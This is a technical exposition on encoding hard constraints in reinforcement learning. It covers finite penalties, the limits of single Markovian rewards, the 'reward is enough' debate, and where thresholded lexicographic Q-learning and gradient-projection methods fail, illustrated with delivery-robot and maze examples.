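Even when outcomes are random, a finite penalty is still enough if there are finitely many states and actions and some policy avoids failure with certainty. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, and an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy among them. Let $\rho_{\min}$ be the smallest discounted failure probability among the deterministic policies that can fail, and let $G$ be the largest possible difference in ordinary return. Any penalty above $G/\rho_{\min}$ makes every deterministic policy that can fail worse than any that cannot. With $G = 10$ and $\rho_{\min} = 1/10{,}000$, a penalty above 100,000 is sufficient.

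*The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies worst-case constraints to the training of language models, lets the penalty for violating the constraint go to infinity. In that limit, an optimal policy violates the constraint with probability zero, provided that some feasible policy has a finite expected return. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, every policy has a value of minus infinity, so one that rarely violates it scores the same as one that always does.

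In many tasks no policy is certain to succeed. Suppose the delivery robot now arrives in 95 per cent of episodes when it takes the direct route, 99 per cent when it takes the detour and 99.9 per cent when it takes the long detour, which uses 8 units of energy and causes 5 units of wear. The robot incurs a route's full energy use and wear even if it fails to arrive. If only energy matters, the direct route has an expected return of $0.95B - 4$ and the detour $0.99B - 7$. The detour is better when $0.04B > 3$, that is, when $B > 75$.

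In general, a more reliable policy beats a less reliable one when the bonus exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra probability of success. The robot stays at home if the bonus is below about 4.2. It takes the direct route if the bonus is between 4.2 and 75, the detour between 75 and 111, and the long detour above 111. Because the designer never states a required success rate, the bonus and the costs of the available routes determine it, so cheaper electricity or a new tyre could change it.

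Changing the weights on the objectives also changes the bonus needed for a given success rate:

| Weight on energy | Bonus needed for 99% arrival | Bonus needed for 99.9% arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 111 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 167 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 222 |

As the weight moves from energy to wear, the bonus needed for 99 per cent falls, because the detour causes less wear than the direct route. The bonus needed for 99.9 per cent rises, because the long detour causes more wear than the detour. An operator who chose a bonus of 120 with all the weight on energy would get 99.9 per cent. Moving half the weight to wear would reduce this to 99 per cent, even though the operator had changed only the preference between energy and wear.

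A bonus above 222 solves this particular problem, because it makes the long detour the best choice at every weight. But the resulting policy may be more reliable than the operator wants. Suppose 98 per cent reliability is enough and only energy matters. The policy that meets this limit with the least energy takes the detour in three quarters of episodes and the direct route in the rest, with an average energy use of 6.25. No bonus makes this policy the only optimal one. Below 75 the direct route is better than the mixture, above 75 the detour is better, and at exactly 75 the two routes and every mixture of them are equally good.

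Massiani and colleagues found the same problem with penalties. In their example, the system can stay in a safe state for no reward or move to a failure state for a reward of 1. The limit on discounted risk allows it to choose failure with probability 0.1. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy has the same value, including one that always fails. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk, where the optimal policy may have to randomise.

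### What a single reward cannot rank

A bonus can put the right policy first and still rank the others in the wrong order. In the version of the delivery task without chance, only energy matters and the robot must always arrive. With a bonus of 100, the direct route scores 96 and the detour 93. A robot that skips 3 per cent of its deliveries and otherwise takes the direct route scores about 93.1, so it ranks above a robot that always arrives by the detour, even though only the second robot is feasible.

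Raising the bonus to 1,000 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the infeasible robot still ranks higher if it skips fewer than about 0.3 per cent of deliveries. The same is true of any finite reward that ranks the direct route above the detour, because the infeasible robot's value approaches the direct route's as it skips a smaller share of deliveries, and eventually exceeds the detour's. Giving the robot a memory of its past deliveries doesn't help, because values are still averages over episodes.

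Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this limitation in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. They consider rules that rank policies by their values $J_1, \dots, J_k$ on $k$ rewards, and ask when a single reward produces the same ranking of all policies in the same environment. Their Theorem 1 states that if any Markovian reward does so, then a weighted sum does:

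$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^k w_i R_i(s,a).$$

A policy's value is a linear function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. If the value under the new reward depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$, which are linear in the same frequencies, it must be a linear combination of them. So if no weighted sum of $J_1, \dots, J_k$ can reproduce a ranking based on them, no other reward on the same states and actions can.

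The rule "maximise $J_2$ subject to $J_1 \ge c$" ranks every policy that meets the threshold $c$ above every policy that doesn't. It ranks the policies that meet the threshold by $J_2$ and the rest by $J_1$. Skalse and Abate prove, as a corollary, that no single Markovian reward reproduces this ranking except when the two rewards already rank all policies alike, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy exceeds it.

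The last exception applies when the condition must hold with certainty, because no policy can exceed the threshold if $J_1$ is the probability of arriving and $c = 1$. Skalse and Abate describe this exception as the case where no policy satisfies the constraint, so that only $J_1$ matters. But at $c = 1$ some policies may satisfy it exactly, as both of the robot's routes do, and the rule then ranks them by cost. The argument about skipped deliveries shows that no single reward reproduces that ranking either.

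#### Does the whole ranking matter?

Despite these results, some reward may still produce the desired behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that every deterministic stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) is optimal under some reward. For example, the reward can be 0 for the action that the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. However, the designer must already know the policy to write this reward, which makes learning it unnecessary.

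They ask for a correct ranking of all policies because training on a complex task rarely finds the best one. If the learner stops at an imperfect policy, the reward determines which imperfections it accepts. In the delivery example, a bonus above 4 would be enough if the designer could count on finding the exact optimum. A designer who expects only an approximate optimum needs to know which policies score nearly as well, and in some of these the robot occasionally stays at home.

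Most operators don't need the reward to rank every policy correctly. They may only need every feasible policy to rank above every infeasible one, however the infeasible policies compare with each other. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) discuss this weaker requirement, in which the designer divides deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and the reward must give every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that even this is impossible for some tasks.

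Suppose a robot passes through two corridors in every episode and must keep to the same side in both. Let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the rewards for taking the left and right sides of the second corridor. Left-left earns more than left-right only if $b_L > b_R$, and right-right earns more than right-left only if $b_R > b_L$, so no rewards satisfy both requirements. The problem disappears if the state records which side the robot chose first, because the reward in the second corridor can then depend on that choice.

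For finite environments with known dynamics, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* provides efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Miura that constrained decision processes are strictly more expressive than single Markovian rewards for separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

Some safety conditions concern what the robot could do next, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks. They prove that an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but no single reward can express it across all environments, except in trivial cases. Staying inside a viability kernel is a condition of this type. A designer who knows the kernel can penalise leaving it, but would have to recompute the penalised states for a robot with a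 smaller battery.

### Is scalar reward enough?

Researchers also disagree more broadly about the limits of a single reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a single numerical reward. They wrote that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regarded multiobjective methods as solutions to special cases that a general solution would also cover. In their example, an agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects might eventually learn to use tools, persuade people to help and found a company.

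Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that multiple rewards are the more general case, because a single reward is a list with only one entry. They noted that a weighted sum restricts which trade-offs a learner can find and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. A learner that tracks the objectives separately can also adapt quickly when the operator's preferences change, and can explain which trade-off led to a bad decision. They saw the pebble collector as a warning, similar to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

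The two groups are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues were mainly asking whether general intelligence could emerge from maximising one number, and the theorems about rankings don't resolve that question. Vamplew and colleagues also describe evolution as having a single criterion, reproductive success, and producing animals with many separate drives. But they consider it more practical to build in several objectives from the start than to hope that a learner develops them.

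For hard constraints, the more relevant question is whether the operator can express what they want as one number. Vamplew and colleagues have the better case on this question, since Theorem 1 limits a single Markovian reward to weighted sums of the objectives. Separate rewards preserve the information needed to apply a constraint, but the learner still needs a rule that applies it. With only energy and wear as objectives, the robot still stays put even when their rewards are separate.

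#### Later work on the reward hypothesis

The dispute goes back to Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences satisfy it. A Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent preferences if and only if they obey five axioms. Two of these require that any two options can be compared and that the preferences contain no cycles. Another, specific to sequential decisions, governs how preferences between two futures change when the same step is added before both.

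Hard constraints conflict with the remaining two, *independence* and *continuity*. Independence means that if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C. Bowling and colleagues show that a constrained decision process can violate this, and the delivery robot is a similar example.

Suppose the operator allows the robot to miss 10 per cent of deliveries and otherwise wants to save energy. Policy A always takes the direct route and uses 4 units. Policy B skips 15 per cent of deliveries and uses 3.4 units on average. A is better, because B breaks the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with A reverses the ranking. A mixed with itself still uses 4 units, while B mixed with A misses 7.5 per cent of deliveries and uses 3.7 units on average. Both mixtures are feasible, so the one with B is better because it uses less energy.

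A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that preferences that reverse like this are irrational, so the constraint poorly describes what the operator wants. That reply is reasonable if the operator is judging individual deliveries, but weaker if a contract or regulator limits the failure rate. The limit then applies to the whole policy, so whether one more failure is acceptable depends on how many others there are.

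Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Requiring the robot to arrive with certainty violates this. Let A be the direct route, B the detour and C staying put. The direct route alone is better than the detour, but any mixture that includes staying put is worse, however rarely the robot stays put, so no mixture is exactly as good as the detour.

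*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) develops a theory for this case. Its "Safety First" axiom states that an option with any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every option that is certainly safe. A finite penalty can only approximate this. Suppose the best safe outcome is worth 1, the worst safe outcome 0 and the unsafe outcome −1,000,000. An expected-reward maximiser will then gamble on the best safe outcome rather than accept the worst one whenever the risk of the unsafe outcome is below about one in a million. The paper shows that preferences satisfying the axiom need a reward with two components, one for safety and one for everything else, which the learner compares in that order. The theory keeps the independence axiom and drops continuity only where unsafe outcomes are involved.

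*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more general point that a scalar reward can encode only goals whose parts are all comparable on a common scale. A goal with a hard constraint is not of this kind, because no energy saving makes up for a missed delivery. The paper recommends that researchers be open to other ways of describing goals.

If every available policy carries some risk, a learner that gives safety strict priority must accept any loss on the other objectives, however large, for the smallest reduction in risk. Any priority ordering without a cut-off has the same drawback.

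## If the goal is ranked first, will the learner reach it?

Ranking the goal above every other objective doesn't guarantee that the learner will reach it. The usual algorithm for learning from a ranking with cut-offs is *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning* (TLQ), which applies thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) to one action at a time. TLQ can work when the lower-ranked objective also favours finishing, as saving time does. When that objective is to reduce energy use or wear, a robot trained with TLQ can wait forever, because one more step of waiting always leaves the goal within reach.

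### How TLQ chooses an action

Ordinary Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. This is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. After every step, the learner moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Once the estimates are accurate, taking the highest-valued action in each state is optimal.

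TLQ stores a separate value for each objective, $Q_1, \dots, Q_K$, in order of importance. Every objective except the last has a threshold $\tau_i$. To choose an action, the learner works down the ranking:

1. It clips the values of the top objective at the threshold, $\hat Q_1(s,a) = \min(\tau_1, Q_1(s,a))$, so that all values above the threshold count as equal.
2. It keeps the actions with the highest clipped value. If some actions reach the threshold, it keeps all of those. If none does, it keeps only the best.
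3. It treats the remaining actions as *acceptable* and filters them by the next objective in the same way.
4. When it gets to the last objective, which has no threshold, it takes the acceptable action with the highest $Q_K$.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a short version of this procedure for agents that must respect norms. It calls thresholds more controversial than a plain ranking because the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. Because of the fallback in step 2, TLQ, like any priority ordering, does not warn the operator when the constraint cannot be met.

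The ranking affects the action values as well as the choice of action. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) defines $Q_i(s,a)$ as the highest return on objective $i$ that a policy can achieve using only actions acceptable to the objectives above it. Nothing ranks above the top objective, so $Q_1$ is calculated on the assumption that the robot will do whatever is best for that objective alone from the next step onwards. Most of TLQ's failures come from this assumption.

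There are two main versions of the algorithm. Gábor and colleagues store clipped values and clip again at every update:

$$\hat Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\tau_i,\ \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q_i(s',a')\big]\Big),$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ and $a'$ ranges over the actions acceptable to the objectives above. Li and Czarnecki store unclipped values and apply the cut-off only when choosing an action. They also replace the fixed threshold with a *slack*, which accepts every action whose value is close enough to the best one in that state. According to Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, they did so because storing clipped values adds a bias, which is especially harmful when a neural network estimates the values.

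### Where TLQ works

The best-known success is on Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which a submarine looks for treasure. The two objectives, treasure and time, conflict because more valuable treasure takes longer to reach. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and others compared TLQ with weighted sums on problems of this kind in 2011. TLQ did much better when most of the good trade-offs lay on concave parts of the Pareto front, where weighted sums cannot find them.

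The delivery robot shows why. Add a middle route that uses 6 units of energy and causes 5 units of wear, alongside the direct route at (4, 6) and the detour at (7, 3). Neither of the other routes dominates it. With weight $w$ on energy, the middle route has a weighted cost of $5 + w$, which is below the direct route's $6 - 2w$ only if $w < 1/3$, and below the detour's $3 + 4w$ only if $w > 2/3$. No weight satisfies both. A threshold ordering that requires wear of at most 5 and then minimises energy selects the middle route at once. (An operator who allows random choices can do better still, because a fair coin between the other two routes costs 5.5 and 4.5.)

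Success on Deep Sea Treasure is weak evidence that a learner will succeed on other tasks. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the original task is quite basic and not always representative of practical problems. *An Empirical Comparison of Two Common Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Issabekov and Vamplew, 2012) finds that features of the test problem affect how well each algorithm performs.

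To predict when TLQ will work, Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives by where their rewards occur and whether they favour finishing:

- An *endpoint objective* has a nonzero reward only in terminal states, where the episode ends. A reward for arriving at the depot is an example.
- A *path objective* has a nonzero reward in at least one other state. Energy use is an example.
- A *terminating objective* gives a lower return to an episode that never finishes than to one that does. Saving time is a terminating objective if the clock stops on arrival. Saving energy is not, because a robot that stays put uses none.

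They also call an objective *constrained* if it has a threshold. The evidence on TLQ then looks like this:

| Constrained objective | Last objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked in the 2011 experiments |
| Endpoint, not terminating | Not specified | Worked in Li and Czarnecki's driving study |
| Path | Not specified | Failed in the 2011 experiments |
| Endpoint and terminating | Not terminating | Fails in Tercan and Prabhu's maze |

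The successes come from individual case studies, so they don't show that TLQ works on every problem of the same type.

Thresholds on path objectives can fail because $Q_i$ covers only future rewards. Suppose a robot may use at most 10 units of energy and has already used 7. A plan that needs another 9 still passes a threshold of 10, although the total would be 16. The 2011 study found that weighted sums performed better on such problems. Including the remaining budget in the state removes this particular error.

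The delivery robot belongs in the last row of the table. Arrival is a terminating endpoint objective, and neither energy nor wear favours finishing.

### A maze in which the robot need never arrive

Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate the failure in a grid three squares wide. The robot starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is two squares above it. The robot gets a penalty of 5 if it steps on the square in between. It can avoid the penalty by going right, up, up and left. If it tries to leave the grid, it stays where it is.

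The first-ranked objective is to reach the goal, which earns a reward $R$, and the second is to avoid penalties. The desired policy is the four-step detour, which reaches the goal without a penalty.

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the unclipped goal values at the start are:

| Action at the start | Steps to the goal if the robot then hurries | Goal value | Lowest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
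| Up | 2 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Down, into the wall | 3 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right | 4 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Left | 4 | 0.729 | 0 |

#### Fixed thresholds

In the version that stores clipped values, with a threshold of 1, only the final step into the goal has a value of 1, and discounting puts every earlier action below the threshold. The learner therefore keeps only the action that reaches the goal fastest, so the robot goes straight up and takes the penalty. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. At 0.5, the final step has a clipped value of 0.5 and going up from the start has a value of 0.45, more than any alternative, so the learner again ignores the penalty objective.

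Without discounting, by contrast, every action has a goal value of 1 and is acceptable, because the robot can still reach the goal afterward. Pushing against the wall incurs no penalty, so the robot can keep doing it forever. If the learner breaks ties at random, the robot may eventually reach the goal by chance. But if moving uses even a little energy and the last objective penalizes energy use, staying at the start is strictly better.

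Tercan and Prabhu suggest that the 2011 experiments did not reveal this problem because of the time objective in Deep Sea Treasure. Those experiments used no discounting, so only the time objective favored reaching the treasure soon.

Storing unclipped values doesn't solve the problem either. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold has three possible effects:

| Threshold | Acceptable actions at the start | Result |
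|---|---|---|
| Above 0.81 | Up | The robot takes the penalty |
| Above 0.729, up to 0.81 | Up and down | The robot pushes against the wall forever |
| 0.729 or below | All four | The robot avoids the penalty but need not arrive |

In the middle row, going up incurs a penalty of 5 and going down incurs none, so the learner strictly prefers the wall. A designer who gradually lowered the threshold to allow the detour would reach this case first.

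#### A fixed slack

With a slack $\delta$, the learner accepts any action whose goal value is within $\delta$ of the best in that state. The detour imposes two requirements on $\delta$. At the start, the learner must accept going right instead of up:

$$\gamma^3 R \ge \gamma R - \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \ge R\gamma(1-\gamma^2).$$

In the top right corner, one step from the goal, it must reject pushing against the wall:

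$$\gamma R < R - \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta < R(1-\gamma).$$

Some $\delta$ meets both requirements only if $\gamma(1-\gamma^2) < 1-\gamma$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$\gamma^2 + \gamma < 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma < \frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.62.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the slack must be at least 0.171 at the start and below 0.1 at the corner. Designers usually set $\gamma$ close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.62$, a reward ten steps away is discounted to less than 1 per cent of its original value, so the learner could hardly detect a distant goal.

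Even a discount factor below 0.62 isn't sufficient. Pushing against the wall delays arrival by one step and the detour delays it by two, so any slack that allows the detour also allows pushing against the wall. Neither incurs a penalty, so the tie-breaking rule decides between them. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.39$, which meet both requirements, the robot completes the detour if the learner breaks ties in the order up, right, down, left, but never leaves the start if down comes first.

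A percentage slack has the same flaw. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the detour lowers the goal value by 19 per cent and one push against the wall lowers it by 10 per cent. The slack applies afresh in every state, so the robot can use it repeatedly.

Tercan and Prabhu point out that rewarding speed in the top objective doesn't help. Suppose that objective gives −1 for every step that doesn't enter the goal. Without discounting, going up from the start is worth −1, pushing against the wall −2 and going right −3. A threshold of −3 allows the detour, but it also allows pushing against the wall. The robot faces the same values after each push, and the threshold limits only the steps still to come, so the robot is always allowed to push again.

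Slack also expresses a different requirement from a hard constraint. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route" with "within 30 minutes". The fastest route always meets the first requirement, but there may be no route that meets the second. They also describe earlier work by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, who proved convergence for suitably chosen slacks, but these slacks are generally too tight to leave much room for the user's preferences.

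#### Why the values mislead

The goal value of pushing against the wall is 0.81, which is correct for a robot that pushes once and then goes straight to the goal. But after one push the robot is in the same state, with the same values, so it keeps pushing and never reaches the goal, which means the policy it follows has a goal value of 0.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't have this problem, because its values are based on taking the best action in every state, and the learned policy does that. In TLQ, the top objective's values describe a robot that hurries to the goal, but the lower objectives determine what the robot actually does. So the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow, no longer describes the policy that the learner returns.

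#### When to make a detour

Even a robot that always reaches the goal may be unable to make sensible trade-offs. Tercan and Prabhu describe a longer maze in which the goal is ten squares above the start and four rows contain penalty squares. The penalty is 5 in the rows nearest the start and the goal, and 4 in the two rows between them. Avoiding the penalty in any one row takes two extra steps, so it might be reasonable for the robot to avoid the larger penalties and accept the smaller ones.

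No fixed threshold on unclipped values produces this policy. Goal values rise as the robot approaches the goal, so a threshold low enough to allow a detour at the start also allows every later one. A slack large enough to allow the last detour also allows the earlier ones, because the last detour lowers the goal value most. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, the last detour lowers it by 0.171 and the one before by about 0.139. A percentage slack allows either all four detours or none, because they take equally long. The designer would need to vary the threshold or slack across the maze.

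### Repairing the values

An obvious fix is to update the goal value using the action that the robot actually takes next. Tercan and Prabhu tried this by adapting SARSA, a standard algorithm that works this way, but the policy constantly oscillated in the experiments. SARSA's convergence guarantee requires the policy to become greedy, meaning that it takes the highest-valued action in each state, but a thresholded policy takes actions with lower goal values when they do better on another objective.

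They next tried returning to the top objective after filtering by the second, so that the robot gives up goal value only when it gains something in return. This helps in the corner next to the goal, where pushing against the wall avoids no penalty and delays arrival. It doesn't help at the start of the small maze, where pushing against the wall and taking the detour both avoid the penalty. Pushing against the wall has the higher goal value, 0.81 compared with 0.729, so the robot stays at the start. The method also needs a threshold for the last objective, and the results were highly sensitive to the two settings.

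A more promising version, which they call *informed targets*, updates the goal value using the acceptable action that is best for the second objective. The learner then no longer assumes that the robot will hurry when the second objective would make it do something else. But the values can still oscillate. Take the corner square with $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.8:

- While the learner expects the robot to enter the goal next, pushing against the wall is worth 0.9 and is acceptable.
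- Since neither action incurs a penalty, the learner may now expect the robot to push again. Successive updates lower the value of pushing to 0.81 and then 0.729.
- At 0.729, pushing is no longer acceptable. The learner expects the robot to enter the goal again, and the value returns to 0.9.

A safety margin can stop these fluctuations from changing the robot's behaviour, but the quality of the final policy then depends on the initial values. Tercan and Prabhu developed the margin for only two objectives, and it doesn't solve the problem of choosing between early and late detours.

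### Improving the policy directly

Tercan and Prabhu also developed a *policy gradient* method, which doesn't choose actions from stored values. It represents the policy by adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as neural network weights, and estimates which small change to them would most increase the return. With several objectives, each objective's return $F_i$ has its own gradient $\nabla F_i$.

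At each step, their method finds the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold, or the last objective if all thresholds are met. It adjusts that objective's gradient to avoid harming the objectives ranked above it, then follows the adjusted direction. To a first approximation, a direction $u$ doesn't lower $F_j$ if the angle between $u$ and $\nabla F_j$ is at most 90 degrees. Uchibe and Doya used this condition in earlier work.

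For steps of a realistic size, 90 degrees can be too permissive. If the return curves downwards, as the height of a rounded hill does, even a step along level ground leads to a lower point. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require the angle to be at most $90^\circ - \Delta$:

$$u^\top \nabla F_j \ge \sin\Delta\, \|u\|\, \|\nabla F_j\|.$$

The directions that satisfy this form a cone around $\nabla F_j$. If the preferred direction lies outside the cone, the method replaces it with the closest direction inside, which is called *projection*. A larger $\Delta$ protects the higher-ranked objectives more but leaves less room for improvement. If no direction lies in all the cones, the method stops.

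For returns that are smooth and concave in the parameters, they prove that sufficiently small steps improve the current objective without lowering those above it, until no sufficiently cautious improvement remains. With two objectives, the proof requires the step size $\alpha$ to satisfy

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\sin\Delta\,\|\nabla F_1\|}{L\,\sin(\Delta+\phi)\,\|\nabla F_2\|}$$

when projection is necessary, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients and $L$ limits how quickly they can change. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, so does the largest permitted step, which explains why the cone is useful. However, the return of a neural network policy is generally not concave, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training will preserve arrival.

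The method can also be too cautious, because it often keeps improving an objective that has already met its threshold. An optional rule lets it give up some of this surplus. In a simple test with two functions and a threshold of −0.5 on the first, the rule improved the second function from −0.580 to −0.554. The first ended at −0.496 instead of −0.450, which used up almost all of its surplus. With the rule, however, the method followed a zigzag path, repeatedly overshooting and correcting.

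#### What the experiments found

Tercan and Prabhu tested the approach with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm. In one maze, they ranked avoiding penalties first and saving time second, so the top objective was a path objective, the case in which TLQ had failed in 2011. Seven of ten training runs produced policies that succeeded in 90 per cent of 100 test episodes.

In another maze, reaching the goal ranked first and avoiding penalties second, as in the small maze, but only four of ten runs reached the 90 per cent mark after 4,000 training episodes. In one successful run that the paper examines closely, the robot reached the goal often at first, then less often as it began to learn about penalties, and finally met both objectives. The paper interprets the dip as the learner trying policies that do nothing.

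The method can solve problems on which TLQ fails, but these results do not show that it does so reliably. Six of the ten runs on the goal-first maze fell short of the success threshold, and a policy that meets the threshold may still fail in one episode out of ten. Some failures may come from the randomness that the policy keeps for exploration. An operator who needs the agent to reach the goal in every episode would still have to reject a policy that sometimes fails.

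In a third test, Fruit Tree Navigation, the learner chooses left or right five times to reach one of 32 fruits at the ends of a tree. Each fruit has six nutritional values, and the learner must find the fruit whose values best fit the ranked thresholds. Every path ends after the fifth choice, and rewards come only then, so TLQ's waiting problem doesn't arise. TLQ still failed to find the desired fruit, as did projection with the 90-degree condition. Cone projection found it with a suitable $\Delta$, but its performance was sensitive to this setting. The results are averages over three runs.

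### Strict priorities

In 2022, Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate developed methods for strict lexicographic ordering, which ranks objectives by priority without thresholds. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the value-based method allows only a very small slack. The policy-based method uses *Lagrange multipliers*, penalty weights that the algorithm adjusts during training.

A very small slack stops the robot from waiting when each wait noticeably lowers the discounted goal value, but it also rules out useful detours. In the small maze at $\gamma = 0.9$, a slack below 0.09 only allows the robot to go straight up, so it reaches the goal and takes the penalty. With so little slack, the second objective matters only when two routes are almost equally fast. Without discounting, every action has the same goal value again, and even a slack of zero allows the robot to wait.

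Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LPPG-RL*, combine strict priorities with gradient projection. For $M$ ranked objectives with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$, their method looks for the direction $d$ closest to the lowest-ranked gradient that doesn't harm any objective, to a first approximation:

$$\min_d \|d - g_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top d \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Training could stall if every update used the full list of objectives, because the only permitted update may be no change. Qiu and colleagues' method therefore picks a random number $N$ at each update and considers only the top $N$ objectives. If no useful direction exists, it drops the lowest of these and tries again. This procedure, which they call *subproblem exploration*, regularly focuses training on the higher-ranked objectives without requiring the designer to choose thresholds.

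They tested the method on a simulated navigation task. Staying on the map ranked first, avoiding an obstacle second and reaching a goal third. The average returns over ten runs, after a million training steps, were:

| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Strict ordering with Lagrange multipliers | 100 | −20 | 740 |
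| LPPG without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

The three methods with the highest goal returns failed to avoid the obstacle, so an operator who compared goal returns alone would have chosen an infeasible policy. In a task with two ranked goals, LPPG without subproblem exploration avoided the obstacle but reversed the order of the goals, with a return of 199 for the more important one and 604 for the less important one. With subproblem exploration, the returns were 587 and 459, respectively.

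The evidence is encouraging but narrow, since all of it comes from variants of one environment. The baselines also depend on settings that the designer must tune, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Under a strict ranking, LPPG's score of 98 for staying on the map would lose to the baselines' 100, regardless of how each method did at the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration noise and count both scores as success, which is sensible but amounts to using a threshold.

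They prove convergence to a local or global optimum of the ranking under certain conditions. One condition limits the step size to a quantity proportional to the smallest $g_i^\top d$. When the chosen direction is perpendicular to one of the gradients, that quantity is zero and no step is allowed. Projection often produces such directions, and Tercan and Prabhu's narrower cone addresses this problem.

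### Random outcomes

Chance creates another problem for methods that apply a threshold in each state. Suppose the robot's delivery has two legs, and the operator requires it to arrive in at least 90 per cent of episodes. For simplicity, count the full energy cost of both legs even if the robot fails:

| Leg | Route | Chance of getting through | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Short | 90% | 2 |
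| First | Long | 100% | 6 |
| Second | Short | 90% | 4 |
| Second | Long | 100% | 5 |

The best feasible policy takes the short route on the first leg and the long route on the second. It arrives 90 per cent of the time and uses 7 units of energy.

TLQ doesn't find it. At the start of the second leg, the short route has a 90 per cent chance of success from there, so it meets the threshold and uses less energy than the long one. The learner therefore chooses the short route on the second leg, and the result depends on how it stores values:

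- With unclipped values, the short route on the first leg appears to offer a 90 per cent chance of arrival, because its value assumes the long route afterwards. The robot takes both short routes and arrives only 81 per cent of the time. The policy is infeasible, although every action passed the test.
- With clipped values, the short route on the first leg has a value of 81 per cent, so the robot takes the long one. It arrives 90 per cent of the time but uses 10 units of energy instead of 7.

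Every robot that starts the second leg has survived the first. But the limit also applies to the robots that didn't survive, so the acceptable risk on the second leg depends on how many were lost on the first. Adding up past rewards wouldn't help determine that risk, because the robot receives no reward for arrival until the end.

In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) examine whether changing the rewards or the algorithm can solve problems that arise because Q-learning makes decisions locally, one state at a time. Their work follows earlier findings by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley that random rewards and transitions cause significant problems for value-based multiobjective learning.

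#### Averages that match no episode

A learner that stores average returns can also misjudge an action whose outcomes vary. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call this *value function interference*. In their example, the user's satisfaction with an episode is twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. One action yields $(7,-1,-5)$ or $(7,-5,-1)$ with equal probability, and both outcomes score 9. Their average, $(7,-3,-3)$, scores only 5. Another action always yields $(8,-3,-3)$ and scores 7, so a learner that compares averages chooses this worse action.

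They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes at each combination of settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Higher learning rates sometimes led to the right action because the stored value then mostly reflects the latest outcome, but they are unlikely to work on more complex random tasks.

If a hard constraint applies to every trip, averaging can also make an unsafe action look acceptable, because good trips offset bad ones.

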